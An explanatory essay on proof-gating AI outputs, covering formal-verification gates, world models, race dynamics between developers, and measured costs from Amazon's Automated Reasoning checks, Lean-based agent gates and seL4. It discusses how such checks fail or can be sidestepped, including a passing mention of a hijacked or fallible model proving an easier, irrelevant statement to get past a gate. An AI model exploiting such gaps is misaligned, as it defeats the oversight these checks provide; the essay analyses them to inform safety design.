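# Proof-gating AI outputs under competition: who would pay for it, and when

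## What proof-gating is, and why competition matters to it

Proof-gating allows an AI system's output to take effect only if a checking program accepts a mathematical proof that the output meets a precisely stated requirement, called the specification. The output might be a piece of code, a payment, a command to a robot or a change to a database. The gate, which some writers call a gatekeeper, is the component that checks the proof and then releases or blocks the output. The method belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses computer-checkable mathematics to prove properties of programs and machines. A proof covers every case the specification describes, including those nobody thought to test.

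Proof-gating requires someone to write the specification and a person or machine to find the proofs, and some outputs never pass. A developer whose rivals skip proof-gating has a reason to skip it too. So whether it protects anyone depends as much on who would pay for it, and when, as on whether the mathematics works.

### One output on its way through the gate

Suppose a company keeps its documents on a shared server, and an AI assistant maintains the policy on who may read what. One rule permits employees to read files in their own department's folder. Another forbids everyone except the owner from reading files marked private. Cedar, a language for writing such policies, resolves conflicts between rules by allowing a request exactly when at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026, *AutoCedar*).

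The company's specification is that private files stay private, meaning that the policy denies every possible request to read a private file that the requester does not own.

Now a manager asks the assistant to let the outside auditors read everything in the finance folder. The assistant writes a candidate change that adds a permit rule for auditors and, because some of the finance files are private, an exception for auditors to the forbid rule. The search for a proof cannot succeed because the statement is false under this change, since an auditor who asks for the private payroll file gets it. A verification tool can return that request as a counterexample. In AutoCedar, a language model writes Cedar policies against a target that a reviewer has approved. AutoCedar reports each failure to the model with a direction of repair (tighten, loosen or expand) and any counterexample, and keeps the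 target fixed throughout.

On its second attempt, the assistant adds the permit rule and leaves the forbid rule alone. This time a short proof exists. Any request to read a private file from someone who does not own it matches the forbid rule. A matching forbid rule overrides every permit rule, including the new one, so the policy denies the request. The assistant writes this argument in a formal language and submits it to the gate as a certificate with the new policy. The gate checks each step and installs the policy. Without an acceptable proof, the old policy would have stayed in force.

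But the manager got less than she asked for, because the auditors still cannot open the payroll file, which they may well need. The check cannot distinguish a dangerous exception from a sensible one that the specification's author forgot.

Gates can also block outputs that do meet their specification. Cedar's analysis tool can give definite answers to questions of this kind for the part of Cedar it supports, but richer specifications lose that guarantee. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a gate for AI agents that book hotels, send documents and make payments, and calls the agents' actions "proof-gated". The paper notes that no general procedure decides every statement its system can express, and that an agent may fail to find an existing proof before it goes out of date, because prices and bookings change during the search. A refusal rate, the share of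 requests that end without an accepted proof, therefore includes both bad outputs and good ones that the agent failed to prove in time.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Proof-gating relies on the fact that checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it. Similarly, a computer may take weeks to factor a number into two large primes, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them. Finding a proof may involve auxiliary lemmas, false starts and a lot of computation, but the finished proof records every step, and a checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, say that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker.

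An untrusted party can therefore do the hard work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the language model in this role as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates", backed by a checker that contains no AI. If the checker is sound, a model that makes mistakes or has been hijacked by an attacker can waste time with bad proofs but cannot get one accepted. The gate must itself build the statement to be proved, using the specification and the proposed action. Otherwise the model could prove something easier and irrelevant.

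The arrangement is about thirty years old. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) had an operating system's kernel (its privileged core) publish a safety policy and accept programs from untrusted sources only with a formal proof that the code obeyed it. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) set out the general method. The code's producer compiles it and proves a formula, the verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the code obeys the policy. The consumer computes the same formula independently, checks the proof against it, and can then run the code any number of times without further checks. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, either validation fails or the altered code is still safe.

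Requiring a proof of safety did not always make code slower. Necula tested programs that select network packets inside the kernel and found them ten times faster than equivalent filters in an interpreted language then in use. The speed came from hand-tuned assembly language, which the kernel could safely accept from an untrusted source because a proof came with the code. But these programs were tiny, and Necula doubted that proving finished code this way would scale to programs of realistic size. He was more hopeful about compilers that would produce the proof as they translated the code.

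The economics change when proof-gating covers an AI system's outputs. Necula's producer proved a program once, and the consumer could run it repeatedly. An agent produces a new output each time it acts, and in the design of Ciliberto and colleagues every action needs its own proof. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to answers under the name proof-carrying output. An authority publishes a rule φ, a test that a computer can always decide, and an answer *y* to an input *x* complies if and only if φ(*x*, *y*) = 1. Before acting, the user has independent programs validate the proof and records a cryptographic commitment to the query, answer and proof, so that an auditor can later establish what the user relied on. The worked examples are tax computation, the conduct of autonomous vehicles and the transparency of recommendations. The scheme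 does not cover free-form prose, or much of what people now ask language models for.

### The world model

The access-control example is an easy case because almost everything that matters is in the policy. Most requirements, however, concern what an output does to the world. Whether a payment order has the right format depends only on the order, but whether the payment will push total spending above the budget also depends on fees, pending charges and the bank's behaviour. Proving that it won't requires a world model, a formal description of the surroundings in which the output will take effect.

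The world model is one of three components of what Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. The other two are a safety specification, which describes mathematically what effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which supplies a checkable guarantee that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. Their definition is broader than proof-gating because it covers whole systems as well as single outputs, and because the guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of an outright proof. They rate verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and they hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

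Ciliberto and colleagues show how the pieces fit together for a single action. Let *s* be the state of affairs when an agent makes a call, *i* the details of the call, and *C* the condition the parties want to preserve, such as total spending of at most 2,000 euros. The world model is a relation *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*), which holds when the call could take the system from *s* through state *s′*. The agent must then prove two things:

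- for every *s′*, if *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) then *C*(*s′*);
- at least one *s′* exists for which *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) holds.

The second line is needed because the first is trivially true of any call for which the model predicts nothing. Without the second line, the gate would approve the actions that nobody had modelled. Since the agent seldom sees everything, the proof must also hold for every compliant starting state that fits what the agent can see.

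### What an accepted proof leaves open

A proof establishes that an output meets the specification in the modelled world, but not that the specification is the right one. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, so every step passes the gate even though the trip is useless. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* names a mistaken specification as the error a proof checker cannot catch. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) proposes a method for having AI agents write software together with its proofs, and leaves humans only the duty of reviewing the proved statement.

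Such mistakes can be very small. Vatsa and colleagues describe a musician who wants her band to be able to download an unreleased album. One natural way to formalise this is to give each user the role "band member" and let anyone with that role download the album. But then a member of any band can download it. No later check would reveal the error, because every later check uses the same vocabulary. In the company's case, a specification about files "marked private" does not protect a confidential file that nobody has marked.

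The world model can be wrong as well. A proof about the company's policy assumes that the server enforces the policy as the formal rules describe, and that there is no unprotected backup copy elsewhere. Even Cedar relies partly on testing. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) points out that Cedar's developers verified the meaning of policies against a mathematical model, but used only randomised testing to check that the hand-written program that makes the real decisions matches that model. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the specification holds in reality. If ε is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000, that lower bound is about 37 per cent. They argue, fairly, that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about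 the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

### Why it matters what rivals do

Adopting proof-gating has three drawbacks. Proof search takes time and computation. The product does less, because the gate refuses some outputs that users wanted and developers may avoid tasks that nobody can specify. And people have to write, review and maintain specifications and world models. In his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike similarly divides the drawbacks of AI safety measures in general into lost performance, development effort and delay before deployment.

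These drawbacks matter more in a race, a contest in which an actor gets a larger reward for arriving or deploying before its rivals. If two vendors sell the file-server assistant and only one installs a gate, customers who mind the delays and refusals drift to the other. If neither installs one, neither gains on its rival, and both leak private files. Both vendors might prefer a market in which everyone gates, but each does better by skipping the gate whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

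Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to pace development. Signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory could slow down alone. Pacing all AI development would be a far larger sacrifice than gating certain outputs, so the petition shows that the pressure exists but not that it would defeat every smaller measure. Such appeals also don't commit companies to act. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a New York legislator, Alex Bores, who contrasted them with OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

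Competition does not always produce the dilemma. If a leaked payroll file would drive away the vendor's best customers, the vendor has a selfish reason to pay for the gate. The dilemma arises when the harm falls mostly on other people or comes long after the sale. It therefore depends largely on what share of the harm is borne by whoever decides whether to use the gate.

Some safety measures spread as soon as somebody invents them, while others can put a product at a competitive disadvantage. Leike's essay gives an example of each. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, and people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the plain GPT-3 model with 175 billion, so no law was needed to make people choose the better-behaved product. DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, launched with cautious restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses, and the less restricted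 Stable Diffusion and Midjourney were more widely adopted. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other respects too. A proof-gate could end up in either class. If it stays costly, each actor can decline to use it, and even a perfect gate at one company doesn't protect people from harm by an ungated rival.

### Two claims about who would pay

One claim is that proof-gating matters only if law requires it. Leike makes a similar argument about safety measures generally, saying that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant costs of this kind unless someone enforces universal standards. Even a company without competitors, he adds, has reasons to avoid these costs, since delays and weaker products reduce revenue. A rule that bound every competitor would prevent any of them from gaining by ignoring it, but a national law may not reach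 foreign companies. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, rejected a halt to AI development in September 2026, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", and a national gating requirement would invite the same objection. The claim that proof-gating depends on law would be wrong if firms turned out to pay for comparable proofs voluntarily whenever the stakes were high enough for them.

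The rival claim is that AI could make proofs cheap enough that no requirement is needed. Ciliberto and colleagues write that AI is removing the labour of writing specifications and proofs by hand, which historically made formal methods expensive, though they have yet to measure what their own system costs in use. Dalrymple and colleagues expect some of the expense to be spread over time, because good specifications and scalable verification methods, once they exist, should make each new AI system much cheaper to check and so reduce the temptation to cut corners.

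How much better provers help depends on which of these burdens is the main obstacle. Better provers reduce the time and computation spent searching for proofs, and they let through good outputs that would otherwise fail for lack of one, but they don't help when an output violates its specification. Even with a perfect prover, the manager's first request would still fail at the gate, only faster, and somebody at the company would still have to decide whether auditors may see the payroll.

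## The cost of each output: delay, computation and refusals

A gate's running cost depends mainly on how often an attempt ends in an accepted proof, and on how many attempts the operator allows. Suppose that in each attempt the system generates an output, searches for a proof and submits both to the gate, and that an attempt succeeds with probability *q* whatever happened before. If the operator allows at most *k* attempts, the gate refuses a request only when all *k* fail:

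refusal rate = (1 − *q*)ᵏ

The system makes a second attempt only if the first fails, a third only if the first two fail, and so on. The mean number of attempts is therefore

1 + (1 − *q*) + … + (1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ) / *q*

Suppose *q* is 0.6 and each attempt takes 5 seconds to generate the output, 60 to search for a proof and 1 to check it. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real system. With three attempts allowed, the gate refuses 6.4 per cent of requests and the system makes 1.56 attempts on average. Each attempt takes 66 seconds, so a request takes about 103 seconds on average, compared with 5 seconds without a gate.

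| Attempts allowed | Requests refused | Mean time per request | Longest time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 66 s | 66 s |
| 2 | 16% | 92 s | 132 s |
| 3 | 6.4% | 103 s | 198 s |
| 5 | 1.0% | 109 s | 330 s |

Allowing more attempts adds little to the mean time per request, since few requests need the later ones, but the unluckiest users wait more than five minutes. To reduce the delay, the operator could run three attempts in parallel. Every user would then have an answer or a refusal within 66 seconds, but every request would take 198 seconds of computation, nearly twice the mean of 103 seconds when attempts run one after another.

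Delays and refusals add up when an agent takes many actions. If a task needs 20 actions and the gate refuses 6.4 per cent of actions, only about 27 per cent of tasks finish without a refusal. The 20 actions take about 34 minutes instead of 100 seconds.

The formula's weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that 20 per cent of requests can never pass, perhaps because no compliant output exists, and that the others pass with probability 0.75 at each attempt. First attempts still succeed 60 per cent of the time, but after three attempts the gate has refused 21 per cent of requests, and more attempts cannot bring that figure below 20 per cent. But if the gate returns a counterexample, the second attempt may be more likely to pass than the first.

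### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-computing business, sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policies. AWS announced the service's general availability in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). AWS researchers An, Bayless and colleagues explain its design and report tests of it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

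Before the service checks any answers, a language model turns the policy document into logical rules, which the company's experts can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true together, compares the translations. If all three agree, the solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the rules and premises, and the answer counts as valid only if it does.

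In one example, a park charges $50, with a low-season price, a discount for seniors, a processing fee, a tax and a complicated rule about credits. A senior with $35.40 asks whether he can visit in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly says no. The obvious calculation gives $35.75, the price with the full senior discount. But if he buys 15 credits for $9, he can get in for about $35.34, even though using credits reduces his discount. The solver finds this case, so the chatbot's answer doesn't count as valid. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer.

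An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, three times each. In the 1,131 tests of correct answers, the service passed the answer 169 times (14.9 per cent) and held it back 962 times. In the 558 tests of incorrect answers, it passed the answer ten times.

They report "soundness" above 99 per cent, but they define it as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals, so a gate that refused everything would score 100 per cent. Of the 179 answers the service approved, about one in 18 was wrong. AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), but accuracy in the usual sense, the share of verdicts that are right, was 42.4 per cent in this test.

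Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on the alternative. The researchers also tried approving an answer only if three language-model judgements all agreed. This method approved 366 correct answers and 30 incorrect ones. Automated Reasoning checks approved 20 fewer incorrect answers but also 197 fewer correct ones, so they held back about ten correct answers for each wrong approval they avoided. That exchange is worthwhile for a company only if a wrong answer costs it at least about ten times as much as rewriting a correct one or passing it to staff. A bank quoting an interest rate might well accept it, but I doubt that a shop answering questions about opening hours would.

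The pass rate is low partly because no human had corrected the policy rules. In a smaller test on Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of expert work raised the number of correct answers passed from 11 to 20 out of 44 and eliminated both wrongful approvals. Requiring three matching translations also lowers the pass rate. With a single translation, the service passed 28 per cent of the correct answers in the main test, but wrongful approvals rose from 10 to 27.

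Amazon's figures also show that real attempts are far from independent. When the service holds back an answer, it returns an explanation that a language model can use to revise the answer. In an experiment on the same set of policy questions, approvals rose from 10.5 per cent at the first check to 23.6 per cent after ten revisions, whereas independent attempts would have reached about 70 per cent. On human-vetted policies from six businesses, approvals rose from 9 to 46 per cent after three revisions, more than the 31 per cent that independent attempts would have reached.

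Whether revision fixed an answer depended largely on why it had failed. If the answer lacked a condition, like the one about the park, the solver could supply one case in which it was true and another in which it was false. About 69 per cent of such answers passed within five revisions, compared with only 25 per cent of answers whose three translations disagreed. Rewording often couldn't fix those disagreements, because the fault lay in the policy rules, where two variables might overlap in meaning.

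Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so checking a first answer and three revisions would take 20 to 60 seconds, plus the time to write the revisions. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the delay grows with the number of variables in the policy, and AWS charges for every validation, whatever the result. The service needs the complete response, so a chatbot cannot display a checked answer word by word as it writes. The service returns a finding but does not block the answer, so customers must build that step into their own software.

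Some deployments appear to be much faster. An AWS article from April 2026, republished in traeai's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, describes a student learning system that checks every response against ten rules. Its response time fell from 8–13 seconds to 1.5 seconds. This is a vendor's account of a successful customer, so it probably shows what is possible rather than typical.

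### Checks on agents' actions

Checks that don't have to translate ordinary language can run much faster. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a gate for an agent that reads, moves and deletes files. Each tool has preconditions written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. A precondition might require that the file belongs to the user, or that the agent has not exceeded its limit of five deletions. Before a proposed action runs, Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, must confirm that the preconditions hold. Rechecking a certificate took less than 100 milliseconds on a laptop, far less than a language model usually needs to propose the action.

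Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions into the agent's work. The gate blocked 12 of them, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked five. Of the six that the gate let through, five were deletions within the permitted number and one moved a recently modified file, which no precondition forbade. The gate also allowed all six legitimate destructive actions, such as permitted deletions. Six is too few to show that wrongful blocks are rare, since a gate that blocked 39 per cent of such actions would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of allowing all six.

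False blocks were common in another of Koomullil's experiments, which returned to ordinary language. Language models split each answer into claims and judged whether retrieved documents supported or contradicted each claim. A formal rule then decided whether to release the answer. The gate stopped all 264 answers that contained a planted contradiction, but it also stopped 6.4 to 25.6 per cent of 203 unaltered answers, depending on how much support the rule required.

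Most of the improvement in that experiment came from changes outside the logic. The gate wrongly blocked 35.0 per cent of the unaltered answers when the language model judged each document separately, but only 6.4 per cent when the model read the documents together and the rule was at its most lenient. A simpler test that looked only for contradictions caught 97.7 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly blocked 4.4 per cent of the unaltered answers. Koomullil rewrote three of the six hypotheses after earlier runs, so I'd treat the comparison with simpler methods as exploratory.

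Even a check that involves no proof can hold back good outputs if it relies on incomplete information. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that examines shell commands, the typed instructions that an agent gives to an operating system. Across 9,930 commands for 482 tools, the program caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 per cent of the valid ones. Its checks on syntax and on whether the named tool exists caught half of the errors with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from the check on a command's options, which relies on the tools' incomplete help texts.

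In these tests, good outputs failed mostly because a translation or description was faulty, and seldom because a proof was hard to find. None of the tests involved a long proof search like the 60-second one in the illustrative example, so they are a poor guide to how a gate would perform on newly written software.

Comparable figures for other systems are scarce. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to constrain AI agents, compares the reported overheads of six enforcement systems. Only one, AgentSpec, had a figure in milliseconds, and none of the surveyed studies measured how much longer an agent took to finish a whole task. This matters because small delays and occasional refusals add up over a task with many steps.

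### Three ways to lose capability

The easiest loss to measure is a correct output for which the system finds no proof. Amazon's 962 withheld answers are examples, as are some cases that are too hard for the solver. AWS says the solver may run out of time on constraints with exponents or irrational numbers. Better translation, further attempts or more computation can recover some of these outputs, and a human can release others by hand, but then the gate also requires human time.

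A gate can also fail because nobody can state the property that matters. AWS acknowledges that automated reasoning needs precise definitions and doesn't suit subjective decisions that call for human judgement. No solver can determine whether a letter of condolence is tactful until someone defines tact, and a definition precise enough for a solver probably wouldn't capture what people mean by the word.

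Other properties are precise but can't be expressed directly in the logic that the gate uses. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, contrasts two requirements for a monitoring system. The first, that an alarm must sound within a certain number of steps, is easy to express in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. The second limits the rate of false alarms over a moving period. Basic temporal logic can't add up numbers, so the second requirement needs a richer language or a workaround.

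When a property won't fit the formal model, the designer can refuse the output, use a weaker check or leave the property unchecked. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to model and check an agent's work, but has another language model judge properties that exist only in ordinary language. This keeps the agent useful, but part of the checking no longer rests on proof. AWS leaves such properties unchecked. Its documentation gives the example of a student who claims he can submit homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The service may find the claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

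The third loss consists of tasks that the system no longer attempts, which a refusal rate does not count. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, discusses a method that would extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as formally verified code. It compares the AI to a physicist who could program a rocket-steering algorithm she had discovered, but not the process by which she recognises her mother. An AI restricted to knowledge it could express as verified code would still be able to steer rockets but would no longer be able to recognise faces.

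Koomullil likewise excludes creative writing and open-ended generation from the intended uses of certificates. A vendor could truthfully report that its gate refuses only 2 per cent of questions about refunds, even if it had already turned away customers with any other kind of question. So refusal rates are worth comparing only between systems that accept similar requests.

The Singapore Consensus came from an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of the main AI companies. Song and colleagues concluded that current models and methods did not allow strong formal assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI, though they thought further work might change this. In the meantime, they suggested proving properties of AI-written code, the software around a model or the measures that contain it. More than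 a year later, *SoK* still described static verification of a whole system containing a large language model as impractical.

Proof-gating partly avoids this problem, because the gate needs a proof about the output and no theorem about the model that wrote it.

### One proof for many outputs

The alternative to a new proof for every output is a single proof that a component all outputs pass through will enforce a rule, whatever instructions the AI sends it.

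The agent in the earlier example makes payments under a spending limit of 2,000 euros. A payment module can enforce this limit by keeping a running total and making a payment only if the total plus the new amount is at most 2,000. The total starts at zero, and any payment that passes this test leaves it within the limit, so by induction it stays within the limit after any sequence of payments. Checking each payment then takes one addition and one comparison, and a failed proof search never blocks a compliant payment. The guarantee assumes that every payment and fee passes through the module.

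If the one-off proof takes *P* hours of computation and a separate proof for each output takes *p* hours, the one-off proof uses less computation in total after *P*/*p* outputs. Suppose, again for illustration, that proving the module correct takes 200 hours of computation and proving a single payment safe takes 60 seconds. The break-even point is then 12,000 payments. A busy payment service might reach it in a day. But a change to the module can invalidate the proof, so a firm that rewrites the module every week may need to make more than 12,000 payments a week to save computation.

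Some designs combine one-off preparation with a quick check of each output. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) describes a Lean-based gate for AI agents in finance that translates policies and generates proofs before trading starts. During trading, Lean's kernel only has to confirm simple statements, such as that the value of a trade is within the capital limit. The paper cites another source for a delay of under a millisecond and concludes that verification is no longer a bottleneck. I find that believable for a comparison of two numbers, but it does not follow for a rule against market manipulation, where compliance may depend on the trader's intentions.

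A component of this kind can enforce only what it can test at the moment of release. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that a monitor which checks one action cannot judge actions the agent has not yet produced. The payment module would let an agent spend 1,900 euros on a non-refundable flight and then block the hotel payment. A proof about the whole trip would catch the problem before the first payment, but it would mean a longer wait at the start and a new proof whenever the agent's plans changed.

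New software poses a similar difficulty. Containment software needs only one proof of correctness to keep any program off the network, but showing that a new program calculates tax correctly for every possible taxpayer requires a separate proof for that program.

Some researchers train models to convince a checker that their answers are correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) discusses these "self-proving models", which a fixed checker questions about each answer. Such training could raise *q*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the checker would still have to examine every answer.

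### Where the delay matters

Koomullil recommends certificates for uses where an error costs roughly ten times as much as verifying the output. This comparison leaves out the cost of delay, which varies greatly between markets.

In live trading, prices can move while the gate runs. A wait of 103 seconds would make many orders worthless, and even a check lasting just under a millisecond could be too slow for the fastest automated traders, who compete over microseconds. A firm that consults a large language model before each trade has already given up that kind of speed. It could add a simple limit check without noticing the delay, but a new proof search for each order would usually take too long.

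Chat users tolerate longer delays, but they are used to seeing an answer begin almost at once. If a company's support assistant takes 15 seconds to start replying and a rival's starts sooner, some customers will think the slower one is broken. The company can reduce the problem by checking only answers that commit it to something, such as a refund, but it then needs a reliable way to identify those answers.

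Sometimes the gate replaces a slower check. According to the AWS article, engineers in Amazon's logistics business used to spend about eight hours comparing each proposal for vehicle-charging points with regulations and technical specifications. The review now takes minutes with a system that includes Automated Reasoning checks. Part of the time saved is due to the language model that extracts the data from the proposals, and Amazon is describing its own product. Still, a firm that already pays people to check every output could save time with a gate.

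For a code release, a delay of a few minutes usually matters little, because many teams already wait longer for automated tests and human review. A false refusal causes more trouble, because a developer has to work out whether the problem is in the code, the specification or the proof search. A gate that takes minutes would be too slow for an editor that suggests the next line as the programmer types.

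Chip designers can tolerate much longer proof searches. A design takes months or years, and the manufacturer cannot patch a circuit once it is in silicon. An overnight search therefore does little harm unless it delays sending the design to the factory.

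## The cost of writing specifications and world models

A proof search, however fast, can't start until someone has expressed an idea of safety in formulas, and it doesn't check anything that person leaves out.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that compares a patient's allergies with the ingredients of a prescription and warns the doctor of any match. An AI system writes the program, and the gate releases it only with a proof that it meets the hospital's specification. Let *A* be the patient's recorded allergies, *I* the ingredients and *R* the list of warnings. The specification has two clauses:

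- every item in *R* is in both *A* and *I*;
- no item appears in *R* twice.

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies both clauses, because an empty list contains no item that could violate them. This is trivial to prove, so the gate installs the program and the doctor never sees a warning.

Experts have missed the same mistake. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program to find the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an automated test later showed that an empty result would satisfy it. The remedy is to require that an item be in the result if and only if it is in both input lists.

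Even a program that meets the corrected specification could fail to protect a patient whose record lists a "penicillin" allergy and who is prescribed amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The two names differ, so the program finds no match and returns no warning, as the specification requires. To catch this case, the hospital needs a world model, in the form of a relation *K*(*a*, *i*) that holds when ingredient *i* can trigger allergy *a*. The program must then warn about an ingredient *i* in *I* exactly when *K*(*a*, *i*) holds for some *a* in *A*. Someone has to compile *K* from medical sources and keep adding new drugs. The program will miss dangerous prescriptions if *K* is too narrow, and it will give so many needless warnings that doctors stop reading them if *K* is too broad.

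### From a request to a specification

Before anyone writes a formula, they have to find out what the users want. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One person would expect 1, 2, 3, 4 and another 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. He uses "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does, and "intent formalisation" for translating the user's meaning into checkable specifications. Only the user can ultimately say whether the translation is right. The hospital has several users, and a doctor and a pharmacist may disagree about whether a mild intolerance should trigger a warning.

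It is often easier to ask people about examples than about formulas. Lahiri and his colleagues built TiCoder, which generates several programs from one request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ and prompts the user to pick the right result. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems. TiCoder also prompts the user only when the programs' outputs differ, so if every program treated penicillin and amoxicillin as unrelated words, it would not prompt the user about them.

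Modelling an agent's surroundings can be much harder than compiling a table of drugs. *Agents as Software* (2026), which proposes applying programming-language methods to AI agents, points out that agents act on ambiguous requests in uncertain, changing environments. An agent that books travel would need a model of refund rules, payment delays and other people's bookings, and companies can change any of these without telling the model's author.

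Someone then has to review the specification. Lahiri recommends testing whether it is sound, meaning that it accepts correct behaviour, and complete, meaning that it rejects incorrect behaviour. Testers can estimate both properties from examples before any program exists. They check that the specification accepts each correct pair of input and output, then alter the outputs and count how many altered pairs it rejects.

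Suppose a patient is allergic to latex and penicillin, and a prescription contains penicillin and starch. The correct output is a single warning about penicillin, which the hospital's first specification accepts. A tester tries four wrong outputs: a warning about latex, a warning about starch, two warnings about penicillin, and no warning. The specification rejects the first three and accepts the last, so its completeness on this example is 75 per cent. If the tester had not tried the output with no warning, the measured completeness would have been 100 per cent. Such tests can still outperform human reviewers. In the evaluation that exposed the GPT-4 specification, they found three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two with inconsistencies from copying and pasting.

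### What seL4 cost

The best-measured case of a large specification is seL4, a microkernel (the small privileged core of an operating system). Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* a proof that its C code always behaves as an abstract specification describes. Before writing the C code, the team built a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which they could translate automatically into the language of the proof.

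| Part of the project | Lines | Effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haskell prototype | 5,700 | 2 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 | 2 person-months |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 4 person-months |
| Detailed specification, translated from the prototype | 13,000 | 3 person-months |
| Proof, with its tools and libraries | 200,000 | 20 person-years |

Of the 20 person-years, about 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into the proof for seL4 itself. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof did not cover 1,200 of the 8,700 lines of C or the assembly code.

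The abstract specification of seL4 took less than 2 per cent of the total verification effort. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, that a specification often takes more effort than the verification itself. Part of the difference is in what counts as a specification. The seL4 proof needed more than 150 invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every operation. Establishing them took about 80 per cent of the eight person-years spent on the first stage of the proof. Some verification tools treat invariants as part of the specification, and by that definition the seL4 specification took years of work.

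The four person-months also exclude later corrections. The first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one, and about half of these were made because of bugs in the algorithms or design. The proof engineers could discuss each change with the designers, who knew what they wanted the kernel to do. A company whose managers disagree about what its AI assistant should be allowed to do would probably need much longer to write the first version of its specification.

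Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, put the cost of the kernel and its proof at $362 per line of code. They compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. They expected a second kernel of this kind to take eight person-years including its proof, twice the estimated effort of ordinary development. They had just built the tools, so a new team might not match this forecast.

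The 2014 paper also calls specifications that fail to meet users' requirements a "universal hazard" of formal verification. The team tried to reduce this hazard by proving security properties of the specification. One was confidentiality, which means that a program cannot learn another program's secrets through the kernel. The original specification sometimes allowed several results in the same situation, so a kernel could meet the specification and still leak a secret by choosing between results according to that secret. Removing these choices and updating the proofs took 18.5 person-months, more than four times the effort of writing the original specification.

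Even the revised model omits some leaks. When a program uses memory, it changes the contents of the processor's cache, and another program can learn something by timing its own memory accesses. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes continuing work to prove protection against such leaks, 17 years after the first seL4 proof.

### What later changes cost

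The seL4 team also recorded what happened when it changed the kernel after proving parts of it correct.

| Change | Time to build | Time to verify again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| System call combining existing ones | 1 day | less than 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | not reported | about 1 person-year |
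| Redesigned scheduler | not reported | 9 person-months |

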